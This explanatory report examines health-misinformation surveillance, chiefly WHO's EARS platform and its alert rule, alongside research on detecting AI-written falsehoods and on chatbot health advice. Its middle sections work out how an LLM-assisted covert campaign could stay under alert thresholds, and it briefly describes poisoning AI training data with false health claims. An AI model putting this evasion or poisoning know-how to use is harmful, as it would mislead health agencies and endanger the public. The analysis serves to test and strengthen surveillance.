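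### Which WHO tools still run

It is unclear whether EARS is still in use. *An Adaptive Digital Intelligence System to Support Infodemic Management* (White, Cabalero and colleagues, 2023) describes later additions, including a dashboard on vaccine topics for 15 countries, and reports that the platform had analysed over 86 million posts by October 2022. That figure probably covers only posts that fitted a topic, since there were already 74 million such posts in February 2022. WHO's web page about the platform still describes a pilot in 20 countries, although EARS had reached 30 by early 2022. WHO does not appear to have announced closing the platform.

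WHO's budget cuts make a quiet closure of EARS plausible, but they are not direct evidence that it closed. The online magazine Think Global Health reports that WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, after the United States announced its withdrawal. WHO also reduced its headquarters from 67 departments to 36, and its workforce shrank by nearly 10%. *Global health systems 'at risk' as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the Director-General listed emergency preparedness among the underfunded areas.

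WHO's other tools are still in use. The Director-General told the same meeting that WHO had rolled out AI-powered epidemic intelligence systems, but systems of this kind, like EIOS, look for outbreaks. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance also still publishes its reports. Its *Infodemic Insights Report* (2026), which covers the second half of March, does not mention EARS but names two online tools: NewsWhip Spike, which tracks how much attention articles get on social media, and Google Trends, which shows what people search for.

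The alliance works with much smaller numbers than EARS did. Polio was the most active topic in that fortnight, with 239 articles that drew 181 social media interactions. Thirty fake accounts that each liked six articles would have nearly doubled the interactions. The alliance acknowledges that such figures do not always show how far a message travelled or what people meant by reacting to it, so its staff also read the comments, where they found, for example, Nigerians who linked the polio vaccine to Bill Gates. Reading comments helps staff understand a suspicion, but they would find it hard to tell a fluent fake comment from a real one.

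### Advice inside chatbots

Some health advice never appears in a post or a group message. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation to see what it had told him.

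Outsiders can't see people's conversations with chatbots, which is arguably a defining risk of AI-generated health information. Bad advice from a doctor leaves a patient record, a harmful drug produces reports of side effects, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view for a regulator to examine. A chatbot conversation is visible only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot, or only to the user if the model runs on their own computer. Users may not notice errors either, since someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a lump may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis. In a March 2026 survey, about a third of US adults said they used AI for health information or advice.

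Popular chatbots usually let users scroll back through their old conversations, so the company is not the only one with access to a record. A patient who is suspicious of a chatbot's answer can often show it to a doctor. But this only helps when the user is suspicious, and it doesn't show a health agency what answers chatbots are giving a whole population.

A coordinated campaign could spread false health claims through chatbot answers. DeVerna and colleagues describe "data poisoning", in which someone publishes false claims on websites so that AI models absorb them during training. Chatbots that search the web may also rely on such sites directly. A surveillance team might collect the websites, but it would not see the chatbots' answers or know how many people received them. The team could ask the main chatbots the same fifty vaccine questions every week and check the answers for false claims.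 This would be cheap and worth doing, although answers change with the wording of the question and the test would not show how many people had asked.

DeVerna and colleagues propose several remedies:

- AI companies should give users a right to their own health conversations, and should disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they flag internally.
- Harmful exchanges should go into a reporting system like the one for the side effects of drugs.
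- Independent researchers should have continuing access to the systems in use, in every language they serve.
- Social media platforms should detect and label AI-generated health content, and hold it back from wide distribution until experts have checked it.
- AI companies should answer health questions only from sources that medical bodies have vetted.
- Lawmakers should extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. In the United States, they should also remove the immunity that Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, might give to harmful AI-generated health content.

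The reporting system would be the most useful of these for finding a campaign. If 200 patients in one month reported the same false statement about a measles vaccine, investigators could look for the websites behind it. But people have to notice the error first. Company disclosures would not fill this gap because, as the paper notes, a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm. The paper therefore calls for researchers to have direct access.

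Expert checking before wide distribution looks much less practical. According to the paper itself, public health agencies cannot check the millions of personalised variants that AI systems might produce. A platform would also have to identify AI-written text reliably.

Researchers in Europe may fairly soon get their first chance to request data on how ChatGPT answers health questions. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which brings it under the DSA's rules on researcher access. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so the duties begin around the end of 2026. Access to users' conversations will be harder to justify, because people tell chatbots about symptoms and diagnoses that they may not have told their families. DeVerna and colleagues accept this, and want any access rules to specify who can see which data,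 and under what protections.

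## How topic counts become alerts

EARS raised an alert when the weekly number of posts on a topic rose fast enough. WHO introduced the platform with the example of a ministry official who notices a few posts about unproven COVID-19 cures and can check the dashboard to see whether the topic is catching on. But a rising count does not show how many people are behind the posts.

### Sorting posts by topic

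Public health and social media experts drew up the 41 categories, which fall under five headings: the cause of the virus, the illness, its treatment, the interventions against it, and information about it. The categories include "Modes of Transmission", "Faith" and "Pandemic Fatigue". The team chose English keywords for each category, such as "symptom" or "patient zero", and adapted them to the other eight languages.

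EARS used the keywords as seeds for a method that spreads labels from one post to similar ones, so it could also categorize posts that contain no keyword. The software treats each post as a point in a graph and links posts according to the words they share. Suppose "sore throat" is a seed for a symptoms category. The post "Woke up with a sore throat and a dry cough" contains the seed, so the software labels it as a post about symptoms. "This dry cough is keeping my kids awake" has no seed, but it shares "dry cough" with the first post, so it gets a high probability of being about symptoms. "Kids awake all night, should they still go to school?" has a weaker link to symptoms and probably stronger links to posts about schools, so its probability is split between the two categories.

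Every day, the software recalculates these probabilities until they settle. It then puts each post in a single category or discards it as noise.

This method should cope well with a campaign that uses an LLM to vary its wording. Two thousand differently worded posts about a vaccine and infertility will still share many words with each other and with ordinary posts on the subject, so most should fall in a vaccine category. But because the categories describe subjects rather than claims, "The vaccine made my sister infertile" and "No, the vaccine does not make you infertile" may well fall in the same category and raise its count equally.

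EARS also identified posts that ask a question, because a large number of questions on a topic can point to an information void. Its detector, a neural network that works across languages, excludes rhetorical questions, quotations, advertisements, newspaper headlines and questions that the post itself answers. White and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the detector. An operator could easily exploit even a perfect detector by telling an LLM to write sincere-sounding questions, such as "Has anyone else's period changed since the second dose?"

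### How accurate the sorting was

To test the classifier, reviewers hand-labelled posts in English (from Kenya, India and the UK) and Spanish (from Colombia, Spain and Mexico), averaging 80 to 90 per category in each language. White and colleagues then compared the classifier with a keyword search that used the same seed words.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English, EARS classifier | 67.5% | 81.6% |
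| English, keyword search | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Spanish, EARS classifier | 45.3% | 64.8% |
| Spanish, keyword search | 35.8% | 62.4% |

The classifier did better on all four comparisons, and its gains in precision came partly from using context. One British post mentioned a colleague's advice to "take a test" for a sore throat and earache. The keyword search filed the post under testing, while the classifier correctly filed it under symptoms.

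The keyword search was a fairly weak baseline, though, because nobody had tuned it. Purnat and colleagues, who built WHO's earlier keyword system, checked 300 posts for each of its 35 topics and rewrote the seven worst searches. Average precision rose from 82% to 87%. They tested different posts, in English and French, so their results aren't directly comparable with the classifier's, but the results suggest that experts who tune keywords carefully can match or beat the classifier on precision. The classifier's main advantage is that it saves labour as people's vocabulary changes and as WHO adds languages. There are no published accuracy figures for the classifier's other seven languages.

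Sorting errors make alerts less sensitive. In English, about a third of the posts in an average category belong somewhere else. If the number of misplaced posts stays the same, the genuine posts have to increase by about 22% to raise the whole category by 15%. In Spanish, where more than half of the posts are misplaced, the genuine posts have to increase by 33%.

### The velocity rule

EARS raised an alert when a category's "velocity" reached 15%. The formula is:

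velocity = (this week's posts − average of the last four weeks) ÷ average of the last four weeks

If a category had 900, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,050 posts in the previous four weeks, its weekly average is 1,000. A count of 1,150 this week gives a velocity of exactly 15% and raises an alert.

The paper is inconsistent about the baseline. The formula uses a four-week average, but the sentence introducing the alert compares the new week with "the mean of the previous week". The four-week version is more likely, since White and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and found that four weeks gave the most useful alerts for decisions about COVID-19. The paper also leaves unclear whether the four weeks include the current one, and the calculations below assume that they do not. The 15% threshold came from analysts' experience and was not chosen with covert campaigns in mind.

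Purnat and colleagues compared each week's topic counts only with the previous week's. A four-week average smooths out topics that jump up and down in alternate weeks, which avoids some pointless alerts.

### How often topics raised alerts

Between December 2020 and February 2022 (about 65 weeks), categories averaged 26.67 alerts each in the UK and 28.96 in Mexico. These figures combine alerts for men's and women's posts. The UK's "Immunity" category, for example, had 40 alerts, 21 for men's posts and 19 for women's.

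The number of weeks with an alert therefore depends on how often men's and women's posts surged in the same week. The average UK category had an alert in about 13 of the 65 weeks (one in five) if they always surged together, and in about 27 (two in five) if they never did. The true figure is probably nearer to one in five, because men and women were reacting to much the same news.

Across all 41 categories, this comes to about 17 alerts a week for the UK, counting men and women separately. If the UK were typical, the 30 countries together would produce about 500 a week. Alerts for questions were additional.

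Most of the UK alerts probably reflected real increases in posting, because chance alone rarely moves a large category by 15%. Real events often caused changes that large. Purnat and colleagues found that posts about age and the risk from COVID-19 increased in 24 separate weeks, after triggers such as reports of children's deaths and arguments over reopening schools.

But alerts this common are weak evidence of a campaign. Even if every campaign raised an alert, an alert would be only about two and a half to five times as likely in a week with a campaign as in a week without one. An operator can also post when the topic is already in the news. The category would then have raised an alert anyway, and the campaign would only make the alert a little larger.

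### How many posts set off an alert

The 65 weeks of data included 28,955,804 posts from the UK. Globally, the classifier kept 34.4% of posts. If it kept the same share of the UK's, and those posts were spread evenly over the 41 categories and 65 weeks, each category received about 3,700 posts a week. An extra 560 posts in a week would then raise an alert, which 300 accounts could produce with fewer than two posts each on average.

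Real categories differ greatly in size, so the number of posts needed would be higher for a popular topic such as vaccines and lower for an obscure one. The classifier also misses some posts, so at its English recall of 81.6%, operators would have to write about 690 to add 560 to the count.

It is also unclear what share of the available posts EARS collected. *World Health Organization's Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening Platform* (McGowan, 2022) describes a sample of about 3,000 opinions per million inhabitants each month. That would be about 200,000 a month for the UK, but the total in the EARS paper works out at 1.9 million. With a smaller sample, fewer extra posts in the data would set off an alert, but EARS would also miss most of the campaign's posts. If it collected one post in ten, an operator's 560 posts would add only about 56 to the count, and the campaign would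 still need to raise the real number of posts by 15% to set off an alert.

The same calculation gives very different results for countries with less data. The last column of the table shows how often a category would raise an alert by chance, if people posted independently of each other and their interest in the topic never changed.

| Country | Posts per category per week | Extra posts needed for an alert | Weeks with an alert by chance alone |
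|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,700 | 560 | Almost none |
| Philippines | 270 | 41 | About 2% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 24 | 4 | About 26% |

In the DRC, four extra posts would be enough to trigger an alert, so EARS could in principle react to a tiny campaign. But the count would also jump by 15% about one week in four by chance, and analysts would soon learn to ignore the alerts. For small categories, a rule that accounts for how much a count of that size normally varies would work better than a fixed percentage.

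Splitting the data by gender has a similar effect. Women wrote roughly a quarter to a third of the UK posts, so an operator whose accounts all pose as mothers could trigger the alert for women's posts with about 130 to 170 extra posts a week.

An operator could also write far more than 560 posts without triggering an alert, because EARS gives each post only one category. For example, they could write 500 posts about a vaccine and religion, 500 about the vaccine and immunity, and 500 about the vaccine and symptoms. If each group landed in its own category, none of the three would reach 15%. In the earlier keyword system, a post could count towards several topics at once, which Purnat and colleagues considered useful for spotting new narratives. White and colleagues list the loss of this overlap among EARS's limitations.

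### Campaigns that grow slowly

A patient operator can avoid the alert altogether. Suppose a category has a steady 3,700 genuine posts a week, and a campaign adds just enough to make the total grow by 5% a week. In the first week that takes 185 posts. After a month the velocity settles at 12.8%, and it stays there for as long as the growth continues:

1 ÷ [(1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴) ÷ 4] − 1 = 12.8%

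The total doubles in about 14 weeks without an alert. By then the campaign is writing about half of all posts in the category and has written about 24,000 overall. Any steady growth below about 5.8% a week also triggers no alert.

A campaign that starts abruptly triggers an alert only briefly. If it adds 600 posts a week from the first week, the velocity is 16% at first and 12% a week later, because the campaign's own posts are now part of the average. After four more weeks the velocity is zero, although the campaign is still adding 600 posts a week.

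One remedy is a longer baseline. With a 12-week average, the 5% campaign would raise an alert in its fourth week. But genuine changes would also keep raising alerts for longer. If a new variant permanently lifted a topic by 50%, the four-week rule would raise three weekly alerts and the 12-week rule eight, and the extra five would give a health ministry no new information. A campaign that grew by less than about 2.2% a week would escape the 12-week rule too.

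Another remedy is the cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to notice a machine drifting slowly out of adjustment. The analyst sets an expected count and an allowance for normal variation. Each week the chart adds any excess over these two to a running total, which never falls below zero, and an alert follows when the total passes a limit. With an expected count of 3,700, an allowance of 185 and a limit of 1,000, the 5% campaign would fare as follows:

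| Week | Posts in category | Velocity, 4-week average | Velocity, 12-week average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,885 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4,079 | 8.9% | 9.8% | 194 |
| 3 | 4,283 | 11.5% | 14.3% | 592 |
| 4 | 4,497 | 12.8% | 18.5% (alert) | 1,205 (alert) |
| 14 | 7,326 | 12.8% | 35.4% (alert) | 21,751 (alert) |

The chart detects the campaign after about 1,900 posts. It would work well for a topic with a stable level of discussion, such as a routine childhood vaccine in a quiet year. During a pandemic, the expected count is hard to set. Vaccines became the most discussed topic in Purnat and colleagues' data in December 2020, so an expected count from that autumn would have been useless by January. If the analyst keeps updating the expected count from recent weeks, the campaign's posts become part of it, as they do with the velocity rule. A news story that led to 600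 extra genuine posts a week for three weeks would also trigger an alert.

### What analysts did with an alert

In the system before EARS, analysts picked up to ten topics a week that were growing quickly, contained many questions or drew a lot of reactions. They checked whether people were also searching for these topics on Google, then read posts to find out which stories and influential accounts were behind the increase.

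This reading could reveal a source. Purnat and colleagues report that mentions of "biological weapon" in connection with COVID-19 fell to 34,000 in the third quarter of 2020 and rose to 110,000 in the fourth. A paper that called the virus an "unrestricted bioweapon" caused part of the rise, and 16% of the posts calling the virus a bioweapon that quarter referred to the paper's authors. The analysts also linked several surges to well-known conspiracy theorists. These sources were public and wanted attention, unlike the operator of a covert campaign.

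The Google check is more promising, because fake accounts can raise the number of posts without making anyone curious. A topic with many new posts and no new searches might deserve a closer look. But the team used searches to decide whether a lack of information was widespread, so it would probably have given a topic without searches lower priority. That would at least have stopped WHO from responding to a worry that few people had.

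Comparisons between countries could also help. EARS let users see which topics were unusually prominent in one country. A campaign aimed at one country should raise a topic mainly there, while news of a new variant should raise it in many countries at once. Local news can also make a topic prominent in a single country, so an analyst would still have to check the newspapers.

According to McGowan, the dashboard also listed the rising hashtags in each category. This would have been useful against a campaign that repeated a slogan.

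### The Sinovac campaign in the Philippines

A campaign of that kind was running when EARS began. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the US military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid, including Sinovac's vaccine. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, with tens of thousands of followers in total, that matched descriptions from former military officials. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and centred on the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". One post in Tagalog told readers not to trust China because both COVID-19 and the vaccine came from there.

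The campaign predates today's LLMs, so it can only test whether surveillance would notice a coordinated health campaign of any kind.

Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) quotes a document in which the US Defense Department concedes that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac". But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters cited, and declined to say whether contractors had run the accounts.

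EARS may have been collecting data in the Philippines during part of the campaign, which began in spring 2020. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but the military told the Philippine government that its messages about COVID-19 vaccines and the virus's origins continued until August 2021. EARS collected data from December 2020, and its 30 countries included the Philippines. If the Philippines was among the first 20, the overlap lasted up to nine months and included March 2021, when Sinovac's vaccine became available there. If it was one of the ten that joined later, the overlap may have been much shorter or non-existent. White and colleagues do not give a starting month for each country.

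There is no public sign that EARS or any other health surveillance system detected the campaign. Neither of the EARS papers mentions it. Purnat and colleagues cite a separate analysis that used their method on Philippine social media from 15 February to 11 April 2021. They describe such country studies as useful for finding narratives and information voids, but they do not mention a covert campaign either.

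The Philippine health department had its own social listening system. *Trends in COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in the Philippines* (2021), a study by the United Nations Development Programme's country office, used one of the department's surveys to explain why people hesitated to get vaccinated. The main barriers were side effects, medical conditions, news about vaccines and doubts about how well they worked. Foreign propaganda was not among them, although it may have contributed to the bad news and the doubts.

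The Philippine government apparently learned about the campaign from the press. *PH reaches out to shed light on US' alleged anti-vax campaign* reports that foreign affairs official Jose Victor Chan-Gonzaga told the Senate the government contacted the US embassy immediately after Reuters published its article. Former health secretary Esperanza Cabral told Reuters she had not known about the campaign.

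Facebook and X, by contrast, had noticed fake accounts run by the US military. Facebook staff told the military in the summer of 2020 that they had easily identified its accounts. X used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to the military's Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. Those accounts were spreading similar messages in other regions. Stanford researchers later flagged some of the military's accounts in a public report. When Reuters asked X about the 300 Philippine accounts, X removed them, citing their activity patterns and its internal data.

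EARS would have struggled to detect the campaign even if its Philippine coverage began in December 2020. Tagalog was not one of its nine languages, so it would have picked up a Tagalog post only if the post included one of its search terms, such as "COVID". It also dropped posts that had no location data and posts that contained only hashtags. The velocity rule would have helped little because the campaign had already been running for months, so its posts would have been part of the first four-week average.

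Without these obstacles, the campaign would probably have triggered an alert. If the 300 accounts had started posting in English during EARS's coverage, with locations switched on, one post a week from each would have added 300 posts to a typical Philippine category of about 270. The alert threshold was about 41. An analyst who followed up the alert might have seen the slogan among the rising hashtags. An operator with an LLM could easily do without a slogan, but could also write in both English and Tagalog, which would make the campaign more visible to a system like EARS.

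Analysts in Manila or Geneva may have seen some of the posts and taken them for the opinions of ordinary Filipinos. Many Filipinos already distrusted China, and a controversy over a dengue vaccine had damaged trust in vaccination a few years earlier, so hostile posts about Sinovac would not have looked strange.

Surveys offered a check on this. According to UNDP Philippines, the polling company Pulse Asia found that the share of Filipinos who were unwilling or undecided about vaccination fell from 84% in February 2021 to 52% in June. Pulse Asia interviewed a random sample face to face in June, so fake accounts couldn't take part. A ministry that saw online hostility rise while hesitancy in such surveys fell would have good reason to ask who was posting. The surveys can't show how much harm the campaign did, because hesitancy might have fallen faster without it. Low vaccination rates in mid-2021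 aren't a reliable measure of the campaign's effect either, because vaccines were in short supply.

### Nobody seems to have tested a whole system

The papers on EARS and its predecessor do not report any test against a known campaign or an artificial one added to the data. The precision and recall figures do not measure how often an alert led an analyst to something important.

White and colleagues report that WHO evaluated EARS in other ways, gathering feedback in training sessions, written reviews and consultations, and holding a monthly technical review of trends, categories and data. Users asked for more detail on vaccines, quicker analysis, easier reporting, and more countries and languages, but apparently not for help in finding fake accounts. WHO's changes included a separate dashboard that divided vaccine posts into 21 categories. These are sensible improvements for people who write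 health advice. Finer categories contain fewer posts, so a smaller campaign could set off an alert, but random variation would also set off more alerts.

The wider research has similar gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation*, Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies and classed 34 of them as monitoring and surveillance. They concluded that the evidence was too varied to combine and relied on indirect measures of success. For example, they praise EARS for working in many languages and for its advantage over keyword search. These are real achievements, but they don't show that the system would detect a campaign.

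A proper test would be fairly cheap and could be run without publishing false claims. Researchers could take a year of stored posts from one country, have an LLM write several thousand posts against a vaccine, and add them to a copy of the data under invented account names. They would then run the classifier and the alert rule on both copies and count the extra alerts. Repeating this with campaigns of different sizes and speeds would show which ones the system misses. Analysts who did not know which copy they had could investigate the alerts, which would show whether people recognise a campaign once they are looking at the right topic.

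The posts from the 300 Sinovac accounts would make an even better test, because researchers may not imitate a real operator very well. X removed the accounts, so researchers would need X or Reuters to share copies of the posts.

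## How false health claims are recognised and grouped

EARS sorted posts by subject, but other tools examine the claims in posts. Some compare a post with claims that fact-checkers have investigated, some label posts as misinformation, and some group posts with the same narrative.

Suppose a rumour is spreading that the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancers, makes girls infertile. There is no good evidence that it does. Five invented posts mention the rumour:

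- **Slogan:** "The HPV vaccine makes girls infertile."
- **LLM rewording:** "Schools are giving our daughters a jab that will leave them unable to have children."
- **Testimony:** "My cousin had the HPV jab at 13. She's 29 and has been trying for a baby for four years."
- **Question:** "Does anyone know if the HPV jab affects your fertility?"
- **Correction:** "No, the HPV vaccine does not make girls infertile. Please get your daughters vaccinated."

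### Matching posts to claims already checked

Claim matching compares a post with a library of published fact-checks and returns those most likely to cover it. Someone has to investigate a rumour, such as one about infertility, only once, and software can then attach the fact-check to later versions.

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested the usual two-stage process for matching posts to fact-checks. In the first stage, a model turns the post and every fact-check into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The software then calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction, a measure called cosine similarity. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but a simplified example can use two. If the slogan is (0.9, 0.4), a fact-check about HPV vaccination and fertility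 is (0.8, 0.5), and one about vinegar as a COVID-19 cure is (0.1, 0.9), the slogan's similarity is 0.99 to the first fact-check and 0.50 to the second. In the second stage, a slower model compares the post with each of the 50 best candidates and reorders them.

To test how well claims can still be matched to fact-checks after rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, edit claims in 14 ways and check that each edit kept the meaning. They compared 12 retrieval methods by how high each ranked the correct fact-check. When a post has one correct fact-check, a method scores 1 for ranking it first, ½ for ranking it second, and 0 for leaving it out of the top 20.

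LLM rewording had very little effect on matching tweets to short fact-checked claims. It changed the average score by between −1.9 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the method. Some methods probably improved because an LLM tends to turn a messy post into a clear sentence, which is easier to match. Other edits lowered scores more. Typing a claim in capitals lowered one method's score by 25.5 points, although converting all text to lower case would fix that. Replacing every name in a claim lowered scores by between 4 and 19 points when the software had to find full fact-check articles. A campaign operator can make this kind of edit by telling an LLM to adapt a rumour to each town, changing the hospital, the doctor and the brand of vaccine.

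A good system should therefore match the LLM rewording of the infertility rumour, even though the rewording never mentions HPV. It should also match the question and the correction, since the same fact-check answers them. This suits a fact-checker, but a health agency that assumed everyone who posted a match believed the rumour would wrongly count the person who posted the correction.

Unfamiliar material is the bigger weakness. The best model scored 0.97 to 0.98 on familiar, unedited claims but only 0.64 on a set of much longer texts on different topics, from another period and platform. Every claim in that second set had a matching fact-check. When a claim has none, the software still returns the nearest fact-check unless users set a minimum similarity.

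### Classifying posts as misinformation

A classifier takes the text of a post and returns a label, such as "misinformation", sometimes with a score. Developers can train a model on thousands of posts that people have labelled, or give an LLM a definition of misinformation and ask whether a post fits it. Unlike claim matching, this doesn't require a published fact-check. But unless the system also looks up evidence, its answer depends on the post's wording and what the model learned in training. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that linguistic patterns do not directly show whether a claim is scientifically valid.

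Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, built a classifier for COVID-19 misinformation that was meant to work on AI-written text too. Earlier classifiers had learned from informal human posts and did worse on AI-written falsehoods, which often sound like official health announcements. The team trained its classifier on casual social media posts and formally worded claims, none of them AI-written, so that it would not treat a formal tone as a sign of truth.

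Their best model, BERT, classified 98.5% of the held-out texts correctly and found 99.0% of the misinformation among them. On a separate set of 500 AI-written falsehoods, it misclassified 15 as true, a recall of 97.0%, while an earlier model misclassified 27. The paper calls these errors "false positives", but they appear to be misses because all 500 texts were false. The test apparently included no accurate AI-written texts, so it can't show whether the classifier would also flag those, such as a nurse's correct post about side effects that a chatbot had polished.

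Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, set a broader test. They trained six models on 96 tasks from 30 collections of social media posts, then tested them on 39 tasks from ten other collections in English, Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian. The tasks included recognising worries about vaccine side effects, distrust of drug companies and false claims about COVID-19. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

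F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The largest model averaged 57.9% on the English tasks and 61.4% on the others, against 50.7% and 59.1% for GPT-4o. It scored 78.5% at recognising concerns about side effects, but only 24.2% at recognising false facts about the disease or its prevention, where GPT-4o scored 24.1%. Since 52 of the 611 posts contained a false fact of this kind, a program that flagged every post would have scored about 16%. These models look useful for counting worries, which is most of what a ministry's communications team needs, but not for picking out false statements when they are rare. None of the tests used posts known to be AI-written.

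### Are AI-written falsehoods harder to recognise?

False health claims seem to be slightly harder to recognise when an LLM has reworded them. In the clearest comparison, *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models paraphrase about 10,500 true and false news items about COVID-19, then tested 17 classifiers on both versions. All 17 did worse on the paraphrases, whichever model had written them. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% on the originals to 92.2% on paraphrases by a GPT model, 90.2% on those by Llama and 87.7% on those by Pegasus.

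The largest drop came from Pegasus, an older model made for summarising and paraphrasing, rather than from the most capable model. Das and Dodge found that paraphrases sometimes changed a text's emotional tone, which may have misled the classifiers. They found no consistent difference on a second collection of texts, made up of politicians' statements. The classifiers had to choose among six grades of truthfulness and were right only about 21 to 28% of the time, little better than guessing, on either version.

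*From Generation to Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. Its dataset, MM-Health, contains 5,791 human-written health articles with pictures and 28,955 AI-made versions. GPT-4o summarised the topic of each original, and five other models each wrote a new article from the summary. The researchers then asked several models that had no special training for the task whether each article was reliable.

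On text alone, GPT-4o scored 0.334 on unreliable human-written articles and 0.183 on unreliable AI-written ones. These numbers look worse than they are. The researchers tested reliable and unreliable articles separately and averaged the F1 scores for the two possible answers. In a group that contains only unreliable articles, the F1 score for "reliable" is always zero if the model gives that answer even once, so a nearly perfect model scores about 0.5. The share of unreliable articles that the model recognised is then:

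recall = score ÷ (1 − score)

This gives about 50% for the human-written articles and 22% for the AI-written ones. With pictures included, the figures rise to about 59% and 46%. GPT-4o labelled almost every reliable article correctly, so its main error was labelling unreliable articles as reliable.

The labels may explain part of the gap. The AI-written articles apparently inherited their labels from the originals, but a model given only a summary of a misleading article's topic might write an accurate article. If GPT-4o then correctly called that article reliable, the test would count it as an error. Some of the original labels also came from organisations that rate news outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate article.

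For *VaxGuard*, Ahmad, Lu and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs write false and accurate statements about the COVID-19, HPV and flu vaccines, in roles such as "fear monger" and "religious conspiracy theorist". GPT-4o found 88% of the false statements, and 99% of the texts it flagged were false. The prompts asked for short, clear pieces of misinformation, so many of the false statements were probably as blunt as the slogan about infertility. The study included no human-written statements for comparison.

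| Test | Human-written falsehoods | AI-written falsehoods | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, BERT, recall | 99.0% | 97.0% | COVID-19; human-written test texts from the same collections as the training data |
| Das and Dodge, BERT, accuracy on true and false items | 93.0% | 87.7% to 92.2% | COVID-19 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o on text alone, recall | About 50% | About 22%, with doubtful labels | Health articles from 2020 to 2023 |
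| Ahmad and colleagues, GPT-4o, recall | Not tested | 88% | COVID-19, HPV and flu vaccines |
| Zhou and colleagues, largest model, F1 on false facts | 24.2% | Not tested | New collections, but again COVID-19 |

All of these tests used familiar topics. Even the collections that were new to Zhou and colleagues' models covered subjects like those in the training data. The results give little indication of how a classifier would handle a rumour about a new disease in its first week.

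Topics change quickly during an emergency. *Misinformation Through the Lens of Dutch News Media and Public Health Authorities*, a study of the pandemic, found that early misinformation concentrated on the virus's origin, danger and spread, while vaccine misinformation grew later. A classifier trained in the first months would have seen few examples of vaccine misinformation. In Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, the researcher Dorsaf Sallami describes the same limitation in traditional classifiers, which usually learn from one period, topic or platform. LLMs are more flexible, but according to the article, some have not learned about recent events and cannot search for them.

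### Two classifiers, two answers

Real posts are also messier than test collections. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, studied Reddit forums about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Two cancer-care experts labelled 400 posts, and an oncologist settled their disagreements. The team then tested 21 LLMs against these labels and chose GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which found 98% of the misinformation.

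The team then ran both models on the other 133,813 posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 and Gemini flagged 3,680. Although the models had almost identical test results, only 1,730 posts were flagged by both, which is 35% of the posts flagged by at least one.

The test probably made the task look easier than it is, because the team picked its 400 posts from those on which several LLMs already agreed. A newer model would not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4o on the test, at a higher cost.

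The level of risk was harder to judge than whether a post contained misinformation. The two experts' agreement was 0.85 on misinformation but 0.30 on risk, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WHO's manual asks analysts to rate the risk of each narrative, so two careful analysts may well rank the same rumours differently.

### Grouping posts into narratives

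Clustering groups similar posts without a list of claims to look for, and people or an LLM then name the groups. It can therefore find a story that no fact-checker has written about yet.

*MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation in several languages, uses software to group similar messages. The software turns each message into an embedding of 768 numbers, using a more abstract paraphrase where possible so that the exact wording matters less. It then compresses each embedding to ten numbers, because clustering works better with fewer, and groups messages with similar embeddings within each topic. An LLM summarises the 20 messages closest to the centre of each group, and a person reads the summaries and picks out the narratives of interest.

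All five posts about the HPV vaccine would probably end up in one group, with a summary such as "HPV vaccination and fertility", which is much more useful than EARS's label, "vaccines". The group should include the LLM rewording because its meaning is close to the slogan's. But the group would mix people who believe the rumour with people who are asking about it or denying it. If 300 of 5,000 posts also claimed that a particular charity was paying schools to give the jab, the summary might omit that claim, because those posts would probably lie away from the group's centre.

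Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the posts. Shen and colleagues ran three clustering and topic-modelling methods on a collection of COVID-19 claims from fact-checkers. BERTopic performed best, and ChatGPT described its topics in short phrases and sorted them into 13 themes. Three raters found nearly all the descriptions at least somewhat appropriate. Vaccines made up 20% of the 18,018 claims and conspiracy theories 19%. These themes overlap. For example, the paper puts a claim that Bill Gates admitted the vaccine would kill 700,000 people under conspiracy theories, though it is also about vaccines. ChatGPT assigned 82% of 130 new claims to the correct theme.

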